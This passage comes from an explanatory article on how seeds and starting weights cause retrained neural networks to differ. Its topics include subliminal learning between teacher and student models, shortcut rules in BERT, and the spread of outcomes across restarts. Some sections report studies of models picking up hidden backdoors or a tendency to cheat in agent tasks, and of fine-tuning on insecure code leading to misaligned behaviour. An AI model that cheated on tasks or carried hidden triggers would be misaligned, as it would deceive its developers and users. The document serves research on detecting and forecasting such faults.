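In that experiment, the teacher and student were copies of the same pretrained model. A simpler experiment in the same paper tested the effect of the starting weights alone. It used small networks with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs that had no purpose. The teacher was trained only to recognise digits, but this also changed its extra outputs because they depend on the same earlier layers. The student was trained only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. With the teacher's starting weights, the student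 then recognised 75.16% of digits. With different starting weights it recognised 9.52%, about what guessing would achieve, and without any training it recognised 8.37%.

Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why sharing the starting weights helps. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of derivatives that shows how the extra outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student with the same starting weights differs from the teacher by Δ, so its outputs differ by about JΔ. With learning rate η, one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

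Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. Copying any of the teacher's outputs therefore moves the student in the direction the teacher moved, or at worst sideways, whatever the outputs are about. If the student has different starting weights, most of the gap between the two networks is random and has nothing to do with digits. Li, Ying and colleagues extend the argument to many steps, where each step helps only slightly and unreliably but the effect builds up.

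Explanations based only on the data normally rest on the assumption that the data contain no information about the seed. Here the data do contain such information, because a teacher network with the same starting weights as the network being trained produced them. Someone who tested the data on restarts with new starting weights might see no effect and conclude that the data were harmless, even though they would change a network that shares the teacher's starting weights.

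### How much has to match

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a student must share its teacher's starting weights to pick up a preference from the teacher's numbers. According to the paper, the student can trace patterns in the numbers back to the preference only if it has the same internal structures as the teacher, and these would not normally develop from different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that this claim is too strong. They trained thousands of students from versions of Pythia with 160 million weights, and counted those that preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did. The controls were trained on numbers from teachers with no added preference.

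| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In all four cases, far more students beat every control than chance would produce. Sharing starting weights therefore helps a great deal but is not necessary. The median gains exclude students that did not beat the controls, so the typical effect is smaller than those medians, especially in the lower rows of the table. But there were large exceptions, including a student that gained 61 points despite sharing neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher.

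Other models did not follow the same pattern. In versions of OLMo with a billion weights, the median gain was 9.6 points between copies of the same model. When the two models were trained on different text, the median gain was 2.1 points if they shared starting weights and 2.5 points if they did not. The preference also passed between Pythia models of different sizes, and between Pythia and OLMo.

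Copies of the same model had no consistent advantage when Tang and colleagues used another training method. They had the student write continuations of ordinary text and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities carry much more information than a list of numbers, and can include those of animal names even when the text mentions no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out animal names greatly reduced the effect.

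While preparing these experiments, Tang and colleagues discovered that the PolyPythias models released as differing only in their starting weights all had the same starting weights, so the team had to train its own models. The close agreement described earlier, which Nishida and colleagues found among the released models, is therefore not evidence that starting weights matter little. The problem does not affect the main PolyPythias restarts, in which both the starting weights and the data order changed.

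A simple statistic of the data can carry some of the hidden preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in how often each number began a reply. The random numbers produced 40–92% of the original effect in three Pythia models, but 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so their order seems to matter more in some models than in others.

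### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One set of student models trained to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of replies when the prompt began with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model. However, Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in Pythia while fine-tuning all the weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

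*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers nearly eliminated the effect. Adding it to a model that had no instruction about animals was enough to pass on the preference.

Randomness in generating the data can matter more than randomness in training the student. Nief and colleagues found that the strength of the effect varied mostly with the seed used to generate the teacher's numbers, rather than the seed used to train the student. But every student started from the same pretrained model, so varying the training seed could not test how much the starting weights matter.

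Models can pass on more than preferences in this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of better letter counting, a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) and a tendency to cheat in a task for AI agents, although the results were sensitive to the exact setup. A developer who trains a model on text written by a related model therefore needs to test the trained model itself, because restarts from other weights could miss the effect.

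## When restarts disagree strongly

A low ceiling means that nobody can predict a single run well from the data alone. It doesn't follow that the data have little influence on the behaviour.

Suppose two rules fit the training data equally well, and half of restarts learn rule A and half learn rule B. The rules agree on nearly every input, but on the few where they conflict, the ambiguous inputs, A gives +1 and B gives −1. The mean run is 0 on every ambiguous input, although no run outputs 0. The seed variance on these inputs is 1 and the mean run doesn't vary across them, so the ceiling there is 0/(0 + 1) = 0.

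The data have still narrowed the possibilities enormously. A thousand ambiguous inputs allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of +1 and −1, but restarts produce only two of them. A network's output on one ambiguous input, a single bit of information, is therefore enough to predict its other 999 outputs without error.

Networks could instead, in effect, toss a separate coin for every ambiguous input. The mean run and the ceiling are again zero, but a network's output on one ambiguous input doesn't help predict its output on the next. The average agreement between two runs is 50% in both cases, but the agreement within individual pairs differs. Under the two rules, about half the pairs agree on every ambiguous input and the other half agree on none, while with separate coin tosses every pair agrees on roughly half the inputs.

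The ceiling can be zero even when restarts don't split evenly. If 90% of them learned rule A, the mean run's output would be 0.8 on every ambiguous input, leaving no variance to explain. Always predicting A's output would still be right nine times in ten.

A high ceiling can also make the split easy to miss. A test might have only 1% ambiguous inputs, with all runs agreeing on the other 99%, where +1 and −1 are equally common. The ceiling for the whole test is then 0.99.

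### Rules that match on familiar inputs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the fine-tuning was restarted, each time from the same pretrained weights. On new sentences of the kind used in training, the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on another 526.

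A network can do well on such sentences by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This shortcut fails when the words change places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the accuracy of the 100 runs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The runs were reasonably consistent on the other five main categories of sentence in the second test.

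There seem to be two kinds of network, though these scores don't separate as cleanly as in the example of rules A and B. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that made some use of grammar and another that treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. It also reports a later finding that grouping the runs by their accuracy on these sentences gives essentially the same groups as grouping them by the valley of the loss where they ended up.

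Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found a cleaner split in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as turning "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Both rules work for every question in training, but they conflict on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

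With each training set, all 50 seeds reached 100% on familiar sentences. Their behaviour on other sentences depended on a second set of training sentences, which the models only had to copy. If none of these had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 seeds failed to learn the main-clause rule. If all of them did, the models strongly favoured the rule. With a mixture, the seed determined whether a run that stabilised finished at 0% or 100% on the conflicting sentences, and the proportions of the mixture affected how many runs finished at each.

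In some runs, accuracy on the conflicting sentences swung up and down throughout training while accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. These networks apply neither rule consistently, so one bit of information would not be enough to predict their behaviour.

Agents that learn by reward can also behave differently across restarts. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports on over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, tested in more than 10 million episodes. In one experiment, 100 agents that differed only in their seed learned to reach a yellow line. They then had to choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was red, most went to the gem, apparently following colour. When it was green, many went to the line and others to the gem, and both groups still navigated competently.

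This happens because the agents receive each picture as three separate grids, for red, green and blue light. Yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid, and an agent can learn to find its goal through either one. The reward gave the agents no reason to prefer one grid, but the backgrounds did, because their textures were unevenly spread over the three colours. New agents trained on black backgrounds no longer showed the difference between red and green lines. So "colour or shape" describes what the agents did in the test better than what they had learned. The result also complicates the example from Hubinger's talk, in which networks always sort by colour, because networks that prefer colour may still detect it in different ways.

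### Options that the training data seem to exclude

Working out which rules fit the training data doesn't always give a list of the possible outcomes. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could check that every bracket closes properly or count whether there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. Both rules fit the training data, because each training string passed both checks or failed both. They disagree on strings such as ")(", which passes only the second check.

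All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings like ")(", one group counted brackets and another more or less checked the nesting. A third group of 18 looked only at the first bracket. This rule would have failed on the training data, and the networks did not use it on familiar strings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they trained on. All 18 had a single layer and no weight decay.

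The 270 networks were trained with 18 different recipes, so some of the differences between them come from the recipe. Within each recipe, the researchers combined five seeds for the starting weights with three for the data order. Changing either kind of seed could move a network's score on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points, and the two had effects of similar size overall.

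The researchers could also partly predict which rule a network would follow without testing it on unfamiliar strings. Some networks had attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other places. These networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Inspecting a network may therefore help show which rule it learned, even when nobody knows which inputs are ambiguous. But the heads did not necessarily cause networks to follow the nesting rule, since flattening the attention made networks with one type of these heads follow it more often. The researchers could find the link between the heads and the rule only because they already knew how hundreds of networks behaved on the unfamiliar strings.

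Restarts with similar outputs can have different neurons, and the seed can even reverse what a network's internal activity seems to show. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (*The Explainability Illusion*, 2026) studied a common way of interpreting image classifiers, which scores each patch of a picture for the class the network has recognised. In some networks, the patches that show an elephant score highest for "elephant", and in others the background does. Small networks trained on the same artificial data could show either pattern depending on the seed, with similar accuracy. Schaffer and colleagues also prove that, in a toy network, both patterns can produce exactly the same outputs. A low ceiling for an internal measure like this would therefore not be a reason to expect the networks to behave differently.

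### Scores with two peaks

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the question-forming task with 80 seeds per setting and looked at the whole distribution of scores. With one mixture of training sentences, networks with three layers clustered around 70% on the conflicting sentences. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% fairly describes the three-layer networks, but the six-layer networks would have the same average if 70% of them scored 100% and the rest 0%, even though none would have scored close to 70%.

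They found the same thing in a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million weights. Training it from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they randomised its last attention layer and its output layer and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to 0%. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run did about as well as guessing or better. The failing runs scored near 0% because they didn't give valid answers. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether they learned the test's format, and their disagreement is weak evidence about what they know.

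A pass-or-fail score can split restarts into two groups even when the underlying behaviour varies smoothly. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. At 10%, the distribution of losses still had two peaks, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of pretraining loss had one smooth peak, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the split.

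These results could explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose the share of restarts that learn a skill rises gradually from 10% to 90% as the networks get larger. A researcher who trains one network of each size will see a jump at the size where a run first happens to learn the skill. When Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks to add long numbers, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose much more gradually.

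Some disagreement is only a matter of timing. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, checked when each of the ten Pythia restarts at every size learned to continue a repeated sequence. In the smaller sizes, some restarts never did. With 160 million weights or more, all ten learned it, but at different steps. Halfway through training, such restarts might form two groups that later merge. The skill also arrived abruptly within each run. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the change and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, and this recovered most of the improvement. (They defined each skill by a single prompt, so the exact step may differ for other prompts.)

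### Misaligned conduct

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how reliably this happens. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each, and fine-tuned matching copies on secure code for comparison. Each model completed 240 sentences unrelated to code, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

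Of the 12 models, two were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither. The cut-off for significance exaggerates how much the restarts disagree. For Llama-3.1-70B, one of the three, the gap between the insecure and secure versions was 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gaps were 3.06 and 4.42. DeepSeek's gaps differ more than Llama's, but DeepSeek counts as consistent because both of its gaps are far from zero. Two seeds are too few to tell whether the gaps would form two groups or spread out evenly.

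The seed also affected when the misalignment appeared. It usually came late, after the models had learned most of the coding task, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training early. The last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 of 40 in one run of Qwen3-235B and step 12 in the other. A developer who stopped the second run at step 24 because that had worked for the first would get a misaligned model, so each run has to be tested to find its own stopping point.

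*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* suggests that training may have less freedom in some cases. It reports 29 runs that trained one model on one harmful dataset, each with a different learning-rate schedule. None of these runs combined better alignment with an equal or lower training loss. The runs varied the schedule and not the seed, so a restart might still find a better-behaved network that fits the data as well.

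### Reinforcement learning of language models

Restarts agree closely in some recent experiments with reinforcement learning. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion weights to carry out machine-learning projects, repeating the training three times from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The seed changed the order of the tasks and the model's attempts at them. When only the final outcome was rewarded, the three resulting models succeeded on 46.8% to 48.8% of familiar kinds of task and on 42% to 44% of unfamiliar ones.

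So restarts disagree where several rules fit the training data but give different answers on the new inputs, not simply where the inputs are unfamiliar. The BERT runs could rely on word overlap or on grammar, and both worked until the words changed places. The three agents may also disagree more than their scores suggest, since two agents can each succeed on 43% of tasks without succeeding on the same tasks.

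*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write programs. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of the final scores was at most about half a point for the model with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 points for the one with 7 billion. The share of the larger model's programs that ran into limits on computing resources varied more, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points under two choices of training tests.

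The Greek reasoning models of Kirouane and Petrocheilos show how little we can conclude from three runs. They interpret the one low score as an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter, and they may be right, but their 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. That interval also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which would be wrong if each run either works or fails.

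### Sorting runs into groups

An average can hide two groups of runs, so it is best to start by plotting one point per run for the inputs on which the runs disagree. A plot of total scores may not show the groups, since they can make different mistakes and have the same score. Plotting the agreement between every pair of runs would reveal the groups.

If the runs fall into groups, one can compute a second ceiling for predictions that use a run's group. Suppose the mean run accounts for 50% of the variance, the difference between two groups for 40%, and differences within the groups for 10%. The ceiling is 0.50 for a prediction that ignores the groups and 0.90 for one that uses them. The remaining error should still be divided by the original total variance, because a group that always gives +1 has no variance of its own, and dividing by that would give zero over zero.

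A prediction that relies on a run's group contains information about that run's seed, so one should sort the runs into groups using some inputs and score the prediction on others.

Clustering programs will also find groups that don't exist. If runs differ along a single scale with a normal distribution, splitting them at the average removes 64% of the variance between them, but this is no evidence of two distinct kinds of network. Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. They had 80 runs per setting. With only a handful, the test would have little chance of detecting more than one peak.

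With few runs, one group may be missing. If restarts split evenly between two rules, three runs will all follow the same rule a quarter of the time. If the split is 90 to 10, ten runs will miss the smaller group 35% of the time.

Researchers can group runs by the course of their training as well. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained 40 networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They summarised the weights at each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as their average size, and had a program assign the checkpoints to a small number of stages. The runs left the first stage by three routes:

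| Runs taking the route | Average passes through the data before the network generalised |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,810 |
| 34 | 2,950 |
| 4 | 5,450 |

All three routes led to a stage with low loss, so networks that take different paths may still behave alike once trained. Whether the path forks depends on the network's design as well as the data. Forty image networks trained on CIFAR-100 all followed one path, but the path forked when Hu and colleagues removed batch normalisation and the connections that let signals skip layers.

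### Forecasting the odds

Even if the data can't show which rule a particular run will learn, they may show what share of runs will learn each rule. A forecast of that share needs a different kind of score. Suppose a fraction q of restarts show some behaviour, and a forecaster gives it probability g. Counting the behaviour as 1 and its absence as 0, the average squared error against a single run is

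(g − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is the Brier score, and it splits in the same way as the squared error behind the ceiling. The first term is the forecaster's error and the second is seed variance. For the two rules, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, the same as a guess made with no knowledge, even though 50% is the correct probability.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to test predictions of misalignment made before any training. It has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a fault such as deception or flattery. In the best method, an AI model reads the dataset and rates how strongly it pushes towards the fault. A simple formula combines this rating with how often the fault appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. The method scored 0.134. The fault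 increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would score about 0.17, and the method's error is roughly a fifth lower than that. Where a case rests on a single fine-tuning run, some of the remaining error may be seed variance, which could not be removed by reading the data better.

Separating the two terms requires comparing the forecast with the share observed over several restarts of the same case. That share is also noisy. With ten restarts and a true rate of 50%, its standard deviation is 16 percentage points, so ten restarts can barely distinguish a forecast of 50% from one of 70%.

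Forecasting each input separately also misses the correlations between inputs. For the thousand ambiguous inputs, a forecast of 50% for each is correct for every input taken alone, but it gives all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns the same probability, for a log-likelihood of −1,000 bits. A forecast that half the runs follow rule A on every input and half follow rule B scores −1 bit. Real networks make exceptions, however, and this forecast gives zero probability to any run that contains one. If each run departs from its rule at random on 1% of the inputs, the best forecast scores about −82 bits, still far better than treating the inputs as independent.

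### Finding when the outcome is settled

Restarts from a shared checkpoint can show at what stage of training a run commits itself to one rule:

1. Train several networks with different seeds and save checkpoints along the way.
2. From each checkpoint, continue the training several times, each time with a new order for the remaining examples.
3. Test which rule every finished network follows.
4. For each stage, work out how often two networks continued from the same checkpoint follow the same rule.

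If two rules are equally common across networks, two networks continued from the same checkpoint will follow the same rule 50% of the time if the choice is still entirely open at that point, and 100% of the time if it is already fixed. If training so far has shifted the odds to 80:20 towards either rule, they will match 68% of the time. The experiment needs several original networks, because the continuations of a single network might all follow rule A only because every network does.

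McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs shared the same pretrained weights but ended up with very different accuracies on swapped sentences, so the pretrained weights did not determine that accuracy. Some of the bracket networks differed by more than 90 points because of the data order alone, even though their starting weights were identical.

The method can show when a run becomes committed but not what committed it, because everything before the checkpoint is a possible cause. Some runs may never become committed, like those of Qin and colleagues that kept alternating between rules. A result for one stage of training may not hold for the next. Even if a network's behaviour is firmly settled at the end of pretraining, fine-tuning may still change it, as fine-tuning on insecure code did.

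### Rare outcomes and single models

Groups can be so small that a normal experiment will miss them. If a share p of restarts show some behaviour, the chance that none of n restarts shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing:

| Restarts, none showing the behaviour | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
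| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about 30 runs, the limit is close to 3/n. Groups this small occur in practice. In one maze experiment, which trained 512 agents to reach a white line, one agent preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Nothing in the other 511 agents would have suggested that such an agent was possible. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.005% to 1.1%.

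The first row of the table applies to most large models, because developers can rarely afford to train one twice. A recipe that produces bad behaviour 95% of the time can still produce one model that behaves well in tests. This matters less if the developer releases the tested model than if someone retrains. Another company may copy the recipe, or the developer may correct an unrelated mistake in the data and run the training again. Training is so sensitive to small changes that even a tiny correction can act like a new seed, so the new network needs its own tests.

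More restarts don't help if the tests contain only familiar inputs. On ordinary sentences, McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs all scored within 1.2 points of one another, so picking the highest scorer would have been a poor way to find one that handled word order correctly. With a test on which the rules give different answers, a developer can train several networks and keep one that follows the right rule. If a fifth of restarts do so, this takes five attempts on average. Adding training examples on which the rules conflict may be more efficient, if the developer knows what the rules are.

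A single model is just as unreliable for judging a repair. Suppose a developer finds a strange answer in a model, removes some training documents and retrains, and the answer is gone. If only half of all restarts on the original data give that answer, retraining without removing anything would also have made it disappear half the time. Five retrained models without the answer would be much better evidence, because that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.
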